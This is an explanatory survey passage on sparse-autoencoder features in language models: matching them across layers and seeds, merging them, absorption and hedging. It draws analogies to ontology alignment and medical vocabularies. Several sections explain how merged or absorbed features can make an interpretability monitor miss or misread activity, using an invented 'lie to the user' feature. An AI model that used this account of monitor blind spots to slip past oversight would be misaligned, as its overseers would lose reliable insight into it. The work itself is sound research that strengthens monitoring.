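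For each feature, the method finds the K tokens on which the feature is most active, with K = 500 in the main tests. It weights each token by the feature's activation there, scaled so the weights add up to 1. It then represents each token by the model's activation at one layer, using the same layer for both features. A feature from layer 12 and a feature from layer 25 thus become two sets of weighted points in the same space. The method requires only that both features have activations on the same text, so it could also match features between a model and a pruned copy of that model.

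The *Wasserstein distance* between two clouds is the least effort needed to turn one into the other:

W(A, B) = min Σ πₚᵩ c(zₚ, zᵩ)

Here zₚ is a point in A's cloud, zᵩ is a point in B's cloud, c is the distance between them, and πₚᵩ is the weight moved from one to the other. The minimum is over all ways of moving A's weights to match B's distribution. Suppose A has half its weight at 0 and half at 10 on a line, while B has all its weight at 5. Both clouds have an average of 5, so comparing averages would show no difference between A and B. The Wasserstein distance is 5, because all the weight has to move by 5.

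Computing the Wasserstein distance for every pair of features would be slow, so the method first finds the 25 features whose clouds have the closest averages. It then computes an approximate Wasserstein distance for those and picks the nearest.

The result doesn't depend on the overall scale of a feature's activations, because doubling them all leaves the weights unchanged. This helps when comparing features from different layers, where typical activation sizes differ. But the method ignores weak activations, since it uses only the top K tokens. A feature that responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge could have nearly the same cloud as one that also responds weakly to other bridges. The distance from feature A to feature B also equals the distance from B to A, so it can't show that one feature is broader than the other.

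### How well the matches hold up

To test the matches, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 pairs in each of six settings, using their own SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. A language model labeled each feature separately, using text that activated that feature, and then judged whether the two labels were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged similar, averaged over five runs.

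| Layers matched | Cao and colleagues | Decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The gain is large on Gemma and small on GPT-2. This is probably because the GPT-2 SAEs are trained on the residual stream, the running total each layer adds to and passes on, so directions persist from one layer to the next. The Gemma SAEs are trained on what a single component of each layer adds, and two layers can add similar information in different directions.

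Most of the improvement on Gemma seems to come from putting both features into one space rather than from the Wasserstein distance. A simpler version that compared only the averages of the clouds scored 55.2% on layers 12 and 13, and 39.6% on layers 12 and 25, where it beat the full method. The full method doesn't need many contexts. On layers 12 and 13, it scored 37.6% with one context per feature, 61.0% with sixteen and 59.2% with 500.

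Even the best method would be a poor basis for copying labels automatically. The judge did not consider the labels similar in about four in ten matches between neighbouring layers of Gemma, and in about two thirds of matches between distant layers. Some of these features may have no counterpart in the other layer, but the method returns the nearest candidate anyway. Cao and colleagues prove that errors in the measured distances do not change which candidate is nearest if the runner-up is further away by more than twice the largest error. A match that meets this condition is stable, but the two features may still not be equivalent.

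The judge also saw only labels based on activating text, so its verdicts provide little evidence about the features' effects on the model. To test function, the researchers replaced features with their matches and measured the language model's loss. For the neighbouring GPT-2 layers, the loss was 3.775 with their method, 3.774 with decoder cosine and 3.776 with SAE Match. These differences are too small to establish which method finds features with the same role.

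A test with sums is more convincing because it didn't depend on written labels. On prompts such as "5+3=", some features in Gemma are active only if the first number is 5, and a 10-by-10 grid of all single-digit sums shows each feature's pattern. For 100 such features, each matching method had to find the most similar *other* feature in the same dictionary, as an engineer looking for features to merge would do. Ten volunteers compared the matches without knowing which method had produced them, and they rated the context-based matches substantially higher than the others.

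Cao and colleagues also used their distance to group the nodes of circuit graphs, which people otherwise do by hand. In 200 circuits, they reduced 50 nodes to 5 groups and 200 nodes to 20 groups. A language model named each group after seeing some of its features, then tried to pick out the remaining ones from an equal number of features outside the group, so guessing would be right about half the time. With 50 nodes, the context-based groups scored 60% on Gemma and 69% on GPT-2, while groups based on decoder cosine scored 52% and 69%. With 200 nodes, the context-based groups scored 64% and 74%, and the decoder cosine groups 55% and 72%. On this test, the full method beat the simpler version that uses averages by 2 to 4 points in every setting. But at 60–74% accuracy, the names are still rather loose descriptions of the groups' members.

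### Why chains of similar features are dangerous

Equivalence is transitive. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Similarity above a threshold isn't.

Suppose three unit vectors lie in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°. Each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.77, but the outer pair has a cosine of only 0.17. An engineer who links every pair above 0.7 and merges each connected group would merge two nearly unrelated directions. If the chain also included vectors at 120° and 160°, the same rule would merge two almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.94.

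Raising the threshold helps only partly, because each link in a two-link chain needs a cosine of at least 0.92 to guarantee that the ends have a cosine of at least 0.7. One could instead require every pair in a group to exceed the threshold, but then the grouping isn't unique. The vector at 40° could join either the one at 0° or the one at 80°.

These chains can arise from ordinary concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a small dictionary with features for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one with a feature for each of the nine combinations. A blue square activates two features in the small dictionary but only one in the large one, so training that rewards sparsity favours the combinations. Suppose the six original directions are perpendicular and "blue square" points halfway between "blue" and "square". Its cosine with each is then 0.707, just above the usual threshold. "Blue"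 is therefore linked to "blue square", "blue square" to "square", "square" to "red square", and "red square" to "red". All fifteen features form one connected group, although "blue" and "red" are perpendicular.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the group is used for. Leask and colleagues used connected groups to swap features between dictionaries, replacing all of a group's features from the small dictionary with all of its features from the large one. In the example, this would replace six features with nine and keep every distinction between colours and between shapes, whereas replacing all fifteen with one would lose them all.

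### Keeping a subspace instead of merging

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such groups in a published SAE for the language model Mistral 7B. They linked pairs of decoder directions whose cosine similarity was at least 0.5 and kept the connected components with more than three members. For each component, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation among its directions. The median ratio of features to dimensions was 1.67. For GPT-2, where they used a different clustering method, it was 2.18.

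They interpret these ratios as a sign that several features share one low-dimensional structure. The ratios are modest evidence of much redundancy, because even ten perpendicular directions would need eight dimensions by the same measure, a ratio of 1.25. They are stronger evidence against merging, because at a ratio of 1.67 a component of ten features needs about six dimensions, and merging the features into a single direction would discard most of what distinguishes them.

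Dalili and Mahdavi attribute such components to concepts with more than one dimension. In Mistral, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. Two coordinates can locate any point on a ring in a plane. But if an SAE uses only one feature at a time for the ring, each direction can cover only a small arc, and halving the error takes about twice as many directions. An L1 penalty also encourages extra directions. For a point at distance 1 from the centre, halfway between two perpendicular axes, the penalty is 1.41 if the SAE describes the point along both axes and 1 if the point has its own direction. The proofs assume idealised data, and the argument about the penalty doesn't cover TopK training.

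A Subspace-Aware SAE instead uses small subspaces as the units of its dictionary, each spanned by a group of, say, six directions. For each token, it keeps the groups with the largest overall activation and sets the others to zero. All coordinates within an active group can vary freely. In Mistral, two groups account for most of the representation of the months, and the centres of the twelve months form a complete ring within one of them. Where a month name was expected, removing the subspace of a month group from the model's activations lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing other subspaces left it at 85% or 86%.

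Grouping related directions keeps distinctions that merging them would lose. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi selected units that detected a family, such as weekdays or colours, and used them to predict which member was present. Accuracy was 86.2% with one group of six directions and 68.9% with up to six separate features from the best ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE). The groups also activated more consistently on the concepts they represented.

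But the groups are harder to label than ordinary features. Automatic labels predicted the groups' activity with 83.2% accuracy, against 86.3–88.4% for ordinary features. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, at 98.7% against 99.6–99.7% on a scale where 100% is the model's original loss. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. "Time" may be a correct label for it, but a monitor can't determine from that label alone whether a text mentions Tuesday or October. The group's coordinates contain that information, but they have no labels, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that individual coordinates need not have a clear meaning.

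### Dictionaries of different sizes

Matching would be easier to judge if there were one correct dictionary, because we could check whether a merge brought the features closer to it. Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs don't find a *canonical* set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

One test of completeness is to add a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the two dictionaries overlap and the combined one includes the same information twice. In GPT-2, features tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary half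 the size. One of them was active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher on inputs that activated this feature than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error was 13% higher.

Leask and colleagues explored the data for each model and set the cutoff at 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. A rule such as "merge above 0.7" therefore does not mean the same thing for every model.

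"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features can be divided. It trains a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's units, a language model picked the feature's own description out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The units also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete, but they suggest that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones.

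Leask and colleagues conclude that people should choose a dictionary's size to suit their task. Training a bigger dictionary doesn't settle whether "Einstein" is one concept or six.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

The features an SAE learns depend on its random seed as well as its size. The seed is a number that determines the random values of the SAE's weights before training. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features between SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and when they trained nine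 SAEs, about 35% of the features occurred in only one.

The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs that use ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where less than 1% of the features in ReLU dictionaries almost never reappeared, compared with about 10% in a typical TopK dictionary. But the ReLU dictionaries explained less of the variance, 83–86% against 89%.

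A feature that appears in only one SAE can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's features was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 at distinguishing passages that activate the feature from those that don't, yet the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of longer words. One interpretation is that each SAE finds some of many interpretable features, and that which ones it finds is partly luck. On average, though, shared features had better labels.

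Labels could score highly even when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. But the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply.

The researchers also measured how much unstable features, those that rarely reappear across training runs, matter. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a counterpart in the others with a similarity above 0.7. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. Unstable features often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because they were active less often.

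Unstable features may still describe something real. Two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features spanned a similar space from seed to seed. That space was large, though, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the full activation space, so its stability is weaker evidence of real structure than the plane example suggests.

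So there doesn't seem to be one correct dictionary that an edit should preserve, but we can still judge an edit by whether the labels people already rely on remain true of the features that carry them. Retraining with a new seed makes this hard to judge, even when a matching feature exists. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched features have the same effect. It removes a feature's contribution from every token at one layer, runs the later layers on what remains, and compares the result with removing the feature's match from another seed. At most 70% of matched pairs had the same effect, and the cosine similarity of their decoder directions did not show which ones. A label that describes what a feature does to the output therefore needs a new intervention test before anyone copies it to a matching feature, even if the two directions are very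 similar.

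## What a merge implies for the other concepts

A merge can also change what people infer about features that nobody edited. An auditor might notice that one feature is active whenever another is, or write a rule that combines several features. Merging two features can make that pattern or rule wrong. People who join ontologies can study this problem precisely, because axioms relate an ontology's concepts to one another and a program can work out what follows from the axioms.

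### Coherence and conservativity

An axiom is a statement that always holds. A *subclass* axiom A ⊑ B means that everything in class A is also in class B, and a *disjointness* axiom means that two classes have no members in common. To join two ontologies, engineers turn each match into an axiom, either A ≡ B if the classes are equivalent or A ⊑ B if A is narrower. A program called a *reasoner* then derives the consequences of all the axioms together.

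An ontology's *models* are the ways of assigning members to classes that make every axiom true. A class is *unsatisfiable* if it is empty in every model (Lambrix, 2019, *Completing and Debugging Ontologies*), and an ontology is *coherent* if it has no such class. Coherence is stricter than *consistency*, which requires only that some model exists. The axioms "every unicorn is a horse" and "no unicorn is a horse" are consistent because a world without unicorns satisfies both, but incoherent because no unicorn can satisfy both.

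*Conservativity* is about changes that may leave every class possible. Let O₁ and O₂ be two ontologies and K the matches between them. The matches are conservative if, for any two classes A and B of the same ontology Oᵢ,

if O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ K ⊨ A ⊑ B, then Oᵢ ⊨ A ⊑ B

where ⊨ means "implies". In other words, joining the ontologies must not create a new subclass relation between two classes of either one. A stricter version covers every statement in an ontology's vocabulary, but for OWL 2, the usual ontology language, no algorithm can decide it in general.

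Prudhomme, De Colle and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology*, give an example of how easily a violation arises. The Provenance Ontology (PROV) describes where data came from, using classes such as Entity, Activity and Agent. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is much more general. It separates continuants, which persist through time as a person does, from occurrents, which unfold in time as a meeting does, and makes the two disjoint. Suppose an engineer adds these matches:

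PROV Entity ≡ BFO continuant

PROV Agent ⊑ BFO continuant

Each statement looks reasonable on its own, but together they imply that every PROV Agent is a PROV Entity (PROV Agent ⊑ PROV Entity). PROV allows an agent to be an entity but does not require it. The engineer has changed the relation between the two classes without writing any statement that mentions both.

In their actual alignment, Prudhomme and colleagues made Entity a subclass of continuant, which breaks the chain. Agents and entities are then both continuants, but an agent need not be an entity. A reasoner found no new subclass or equivalence relations within any of the ontologies they joined. However, the alignment also equates Activity with a kind of occurrent, so nothing can be both an agent and an activity, although PROV's designers explicitly wanted to allow this. Prudhomme and colleagues accepted the change because they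 considered BFO's division between continuants and occurrents worth keeping and found no example in PROV's documentation that it would exclude. Their conservativity test did not count the change because it covered only subclass and equivalence relations.

### Removing or weakening matches

The simplest repair is to delete matches until the problems disappear. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (Santos, Faria and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that looks for *conflict sets*, which are minimal sets of matches that together place some class under two disjoint ones. The program deletes the match that occurs in the most conflict sets and repeats this until none are left. Among 9,008 matches between an anatomy ontology and SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, it found 25,351 conflict sets and resolved them by deleting 659 matches.

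Some of the deleted matches are correct. On another set of matches between the same two vocabularies, repair raised precision from 89.6% to 93.5% and lowered recall from 68.3% to 67.5%. A variant that relied heavily on the matching program's confidence scores lowered recall to 51.7%. Logic alone cannot prevent these losses, because deleting a correct match may resolve a conflict just as well as deleting a wrong one. Lambrix therefore wants a domain expert to approve each repair.

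Weakening a match is a less destructive repair than deleting it. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) joined two British data standards, the Information Exchange Standard (IES) for defence and security data and HQDM, the data model beneath the National Digital Twin. An expert had matched 10 pairs of classes and 3 pairs of properties. When all 13 matches were treated as equivalences, the joined ontology passed the consistency check, but 100 more classes became unsatisfiable, including "witness" and "customer", and 218 new subclass relations appeared within IES.

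All 100 newly unsatisfiable classes resulted from one match, an equivalence with HQDM's class "participant". That class was already unsatisfiable before the merge, as were 38 other HQDM classes. Making a class equivalent to an unsatisfiable one makes that class and all its subclasses unsatisfiable too. Replacing the match with a subclass relation to HQDM's broader class "state" left no newly unsatisfiable classes.

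Rovai's method, *orientation search*, first adds each match in one direction, as A ⊑ B. If the reasoner finds a newly unsatisfiable class or a conservativity violation, the method replaces B with the class above it and tries again. It then tries adding B ⊑ A, which would complete the equivalence, and keeps it only if the reasoner still finds no problem. The search produced 21 one-way axioms that caused neither kind of problem, and eight of the 13 matches survived as full equivalences. For each match that stayed one-way, the reasoner's output showed why. For example, making every HQDM "individual" an IES "entity" would have created 104 violations, including one that made every arrest an entity. An older repair tool, given the ten class matches, also found a safe solution, but it weakened them all in the same direction and lost all five class equivalences that orientation search had kept.

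Weakening a match doesn't help if it points to the wrong class. When Rovai also joined IES to BFO, mapping IES's "entity" to "material entity" caused no problems on its own. With three other matches in place, it made 101 classes unsatisfiable, and weakening it to a subclass relation still left 100. Mapping "entity" to BFO's "history", the class for everything that happens to a material thing, left no unsatisfiable classes.

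### What a reasoner catches

In *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026), Rovai separated the contributions of human review and automatic checks. A matching program proposed 90 matches between IES and other ontologies. A reviewer rejected some, mostly pairs of classes that shared a name but not a meaning, and added others. A separate certification step compared the classes above each matched pair and weakened any match that the two hierarchies didn't support. It weakened 56 of the 90 raw matches. A reasoner then counted the remaining problems in the twelve pairs of ontologies that had classes in common.

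| Matches used | Newly unsatisfiable classes | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 97 | 526 |
| Certified only | 57 | 0 |
| Reviewed only | 89 | 73 |
| Reviewed and certified | 52 | 0 |

With both steps, eleven of the twelve pairs had no problems. The remaining 52 unsatisfiable classes all came from one match with another of HQDM's empty classes.

When Rovai joined IES to three building ontologies at once, five classes became unsatisfiable, even though each pair had passed the test. The cause was a match between two meanings of "floor", which is the structure people walk on in the building extension of IES and a level of a building in the ontology Brick. Neither ontology's axioms ruled out the match, but a third ontology made building elements disjoint from zones, and its matches put Brick's floors under both. Rejecting the match between the two meanings fixed the problem.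 The joined ontologies then implied 290 subclass relations that nobody had written down between classes of different building ontologies. These relations do not violate conservativity, because each one connects two ontologies, and such connections are the reason for joining them.

A wrong match can also pass a reasoner's test. In IES, an "event" is a happening with participants, while in HQDM it is an instantaneous boundary. Rovai considers the two different, but equating them passed because no axiom contradicts the match.

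### The same problem in a table of features

We can look for implications among the features in a dictionary by recording which features are active on which inputs, since the dictionary has no axioms to derive them from. In an invented example, L is "lie to the user", F is "fictional lie" and Q is "first-person speech". Feature M replaces L and F and is active wherever either was.

| Input | L | F | Q | M |
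|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | active | – | active | active |
| x2 | active | – | – | active |
| x3 | – | active | active | active |
| x4 | – | active | – | active |
| x5 | – | – | – | – |
| x6 | – | – | – | – |

As with attributes in formal concept analysis, one feature implies another if every input that activates the first also activates the second. Before the merge, Q implies neither L nor F, because x3 activates Q but not L, and x1 activates Q but not F. After the merge, Q implies M. If M keeps the label "lie to the user", a reader will infer that all first-person speech is a lie to the user, although nobody edited Q or its label.

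The false inference comes from the label. Giving M the old label "lie to the user" makes "first-person speech" appear to imply "lie to the user", a new relation between two labels that existed before the merge. If M were labeled "lie to the user or in fiction", the new implication would only restate something already true of the old table, where every input that activated Q also activated L or F.

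For any other feature X, the general rules are:

- X implies M if every input that activates X activated L or F.
- M implies X only if L and F both implied X.

More features can therefore imply the merged feature M than implied L, and M can imply fewer features than L did. Suppose a feature for "text addressed to the user" is active only on x1 and x2. L implied that feature, but M does not, so an overseer can no longer assume that an alarm from "lie to the user" concerns something the user was told. An ontology can't lose an implication in this way, because adding an axiom never cancels a consequence of the existing ones.

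Deleting F instead of merging it would create no new implication among the remaining features. Whether Q implies L depends only on the columns for Q and L, so x3 remains a counterexample after the column for F is removed. This argument assumes that the other columns stay fixed. Under TopK they may change, because deleting a feature frees a place among the k active ones and another feature may become active.

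### How far the analogy holds

The ontology argument assumes that someone has stated how the concepts are related. For features, the nearest substitute is a rule written by an overseer, such as "a lie to the user never occurs inside a story". If an ontology contained this rule and the axiom that every fictional lie occurs inside a story, equating the two kinds of lie would make it incoherent, because neither kind could then have any members. In a dictionary, M would stay active on x1 to x4, and the rule would be false for x3 and x4. The counterpart of an unsatisfiable class is therefore a broken rule, which can reveal a bad merge only if someone has written the rule. IES has the same weakness because it has no disjointness axioms.

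Patterns of which features are active together can also stand in for axioms, but they only describe the measured inputs. The arrows in a circuit graph are a third substitute, and a merge can make them misleading too. Suppose feature A strengthens L, and F strengthens feature B, but A has no influence on B. If the graph shows L and F as one box, it has an arrow from A to the box and another from the box to B, so a reader will probably infer that A affects B.

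An input either belongs to a class or doesn't, but a feature can be active to different degrees. If M is only weakly active on x3, Q implies M when any activation counts but not when a monitor ignores weak ones. A claim that one feature implies another therefore has to specify an activation threshold.

An overseer can reliably chain subclass relations, because they have no exceptions, but not similarity scores or regularities that have exceptions. Suppose 90 of the 100 inputs that activate feature A also activate B, and 900 of the 1,000 that activate B also activate C. Those 90 inputs could all be among the 100 that activate B but not C, and the other 10 might not activate C either, so A and C may never be active together. An overseer who chained the two regularities to infer C from A would then be wrong every time.

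A reasoner could check whether an overseer's rules contradict one another, but only data can show whether the rules hold for the network's features. One can still count the implications that a merge adds on a fixed set of inputs. Rovai's "floor" example suggests checking all the rules and merges together, because a merge that looks harmless on its own may break a rule that someone else relies on.

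### How medical vocabularies handle merges

Silent changes of meaning matter to hospitals because a code entered in a patient's record decades ago still has to mean what the doctor meant. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) sets out the principle of *concept permanence*, which says that a concept's name may change but its meaning may not. A vocabulary's maintainers can rename "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" when they add another kind, provided the old code always meant the implantable kind. They can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", because a patient who received the older diagnosis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C. They also can't delete the old concept, even if doctors no longer use it.

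Cimino also recommends identifiers that carry no meaning. If a code's digits encode a concept's place in a hierarchy, reclassifying the concept requires changing its code. Cimino wants maintainers to avoid reusing an old code for a new concept.

SNOMED CT follows these principles by retiring concepts instead of deleting them. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components*, based on the January 2026 editorial guide, requires a reason for each retirement. The reason determines how editors may link the old concept to a successor. The main cases are:

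| Reason for retirement | Link to successor | Number of successors |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Same as | Exactly one |
| Ambiguous | Possibly equivalent to | One or more |
| Erroneous | Replaced by | Exactly one |
| Outdated | Replaced by, possibly replaced by, or none | Depends on the link |
| Meaning unknown | None | None |

"Same as" links only concepts with the same meaning, even if their names differ. "Replaced by" links an old concept to a successor that is not equivalent. According to SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY*, the successor should be the closest useful concept and no more specific than the old one. These labels therefore show whether hospital software may treat the old and new codes as interchangeable.

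By these rules, L and F are not duplicates, so an editor could not merge them with a "same as" link. The natural solution would be to keep both and add "lie" as a broader concept above them. For people who want less detail, Cimino suggests a simplified view that displays specific concepts as synonyms of the broader one while the vocabulary keeps them separate. A feature browser could do the same without changing the dictionary. If an engineer has to remove L and F to save memory, M should get a new identifier, and L and F should each get a "replaced by" link to it. A monitor looking for L would then find a retired feature, and someone would have to decide whether the broader M is an acceptable substitute.

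Keeping a concept's meaning fixed is difficult even for professional editors. Ceusters and Mullin, in *Expanding Evolutionary Terminology Auditing with Historic Formal and Linguistic Intensions* (2019), examined 34 versions of SNOMED CT. They treated the broader concepts above each concept as its formal intension, and only 15% of 403,360 concepts kept the same set throughout. A change may be an improvement, but some were clearly accidents. "Bacterial sepsis" lost seven broader concepts, including "infection of bloodstream", apparently because it had inherited them through "septicemia", which editors had retired as a duplicate. A search for all bloodstream infections could then have missed patients with bacterial sepsis. Ceusters and Mullin inspected 100 randomly chosen concepts with the same pattern and judged that 91 lacked at least one broader concept they should have had.

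Deletion was harmful here because SNOMED CT stores relations as links, and removing a concept can cut the links that pass through it. Similarly, deleting a node from a circuit graph can remove the only visible path between two others. Deleting a column from a table of activations leaves the other columns intact.

Some name changes also changed what a concept meant. Ceusters and Mullin checked 200 concepts with undocumented name changes that their program had not recognised as harmless, and 15 had clearly changed meaning. For example, "night cramps" had become "cramp in lower leg associated with rest" under the same identifier.

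Permanent identifiers are also not enough for concepts whose meaning depends on the rest of the vocabulary. The usual example is a code such as "other pneumonia, not elsewhere classified", which covers fewer cases each time editors add a more specific code. Cimino advises against such codes, and SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* rules them out. Feature dictionaries can't avoid the problem so easily, because which inputs activate a feature depends on the model and, under TopK, on the other features. A permanent identifier for a feature would therefore have to include the dictionary and model versions as well as the feature's number.

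## Merges that training produces by itself

A dictionary can merge concepts before anyone edits it. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, and mixing two related concepts often achieves this better than keeping them apart. As a result, the labels people write may be wrong even before the dictionary is edited.

### Absorption

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular unit vectors a and d. Every dog is an animal, so the activation is a + d for a dog and a for any other animal. An SAE with two features could learn a and d separately, but then both features would be active at strength 1 on a dog, giving an L1 penalty of 2.

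The SAE could instead learn a and the joint direction (a + d)/√2. The joint feature alone reconstructs a dog's activation exactly, at a strength of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41. For any other animal, the penalty is still 1. Reconstruction is perfect with either dictionary, so the second has the lower loss as long as the data contain some dogs.

This works only if the first feature is inactive on dogs. Encoder weights of a − d achieve that, since they give a match of 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. The first feature now means "animal, except dog", but people who read its strongest examples will see various animals and label it "animal".

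Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that the loss falls steadily as more of the general direction moves into the specific feature. Training can therefore get there in small steps. If a share δ of a has moved into the "dog" feature and decoder directions have length 1, the penalty on a dog is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. If decoder directions can grow longer, as the published proof allows, it falls further, to 1. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption still frees one of the k places for another feature.

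Merging the two invented lying features, 412 and 977, lowered precision and left recall unchanged. Absorption lowers recall instead. The "animal" feature misses every dog, but everything that activates it is still an animal, so its precision is unchanged. A test that compares the feature's activating passages with random inactive ones will rarely include a dog. Harder negatives, drawn from features with similar decoder directions, are more likely to reveal the gap, because the cosine between a and the joint direction is 0.71.

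The effects of both features change too. Setting "animal" to zero does nothing to a sentence about a dog, and setting "dog" to zero also removes the information that the dog is an animal.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. An SAE with four features recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the feature for the general concept became inactive whenever the specific concept was present.

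Absorption can also be partial. When the general concept's strength varied slightly, its feature activated at only 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs with both concepts at full strength, and not at all once the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both. A monitor that ignores weak activations would therefore miss some inputs even when absorption is partial.

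### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in language models, the researchers used the first letter of a word, a general concept with a definite answer for every input. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier fitted to labeled activations, on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. Then, in each Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, they took the feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's and measured how well it detected the letter.

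None of the SAEs matched the probes. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

One feature in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell it. A feature for variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature was therefore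 supplying the first letter, which its label doesn't suggest.

The *absorption rate* is the share of such cases among the words whose first letter the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as a case if all the main features for that letter are inactive, removing one other feature hurts the model's answer far more than removing any of the rest, and that feature's decoder direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

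Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on two more small models. The rate rose with larger dictionaries and fewer active features per token. Changing either setting reduced absorption in some cases but never removed it.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several specific features share the general direction. The measurement also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma. By then the model has copied the letter to a later position, so removing features at the word has little effect. But first letters may be an unusually bad case, because each letter covers thousands of words, many of which have their own feature that can absorb it. A concept with fewer common subtypes may have fewer gaps.

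### Splitting

A larger dictionary may also *split* a general feature into several specific ones. One Gemma Scope SAE split "starts with L" into a feature for lowercase l and another for capital L. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by predicting the first letter from the best feature, then from the best two, and so on. They count an extra feature as part of a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

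Splitting is fairly harmless to people who read the new labels, since the two features together cover what one feature covered before. It causes errors when someone copies the label "starts with L" from a smaller dictionary to the closest feature in a larger one, because that feature covers only one of the two cases. Absorption is harder to repair, because even the combined letter features miss "short", and the missing words are scattered across features whose labels don't mention letters.

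### Hedging

A dictionary with too few features has a different problem. Suppose an SAE has only one feature for both "animal" and "dog". The feature would be easiest to label if it learned only "animal". In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained such an SAE on data where the general concept was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in a fifth of those. The feature's direction mixed the two concepts, with about a quarter as much of the specific one as of the general one.

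The feature leans towards d because this lowers the average error. If its direction is exactly a, other animals have no error and each dog has a squared error of 1, for an average of 0.05 over all inputs. Turning the direction about 13° towards d reconstructs other animals slightly worse and dogs much better, which lowers the average to 0.038. The researchers call this *hedging*. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here, because leaning towards d doesn't make the feature active on any more inputs. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature includes a negative amount of the missing one.

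| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Condition | One concept (almost) always occurs with another | Two concepts are correlated, positively or negatively |
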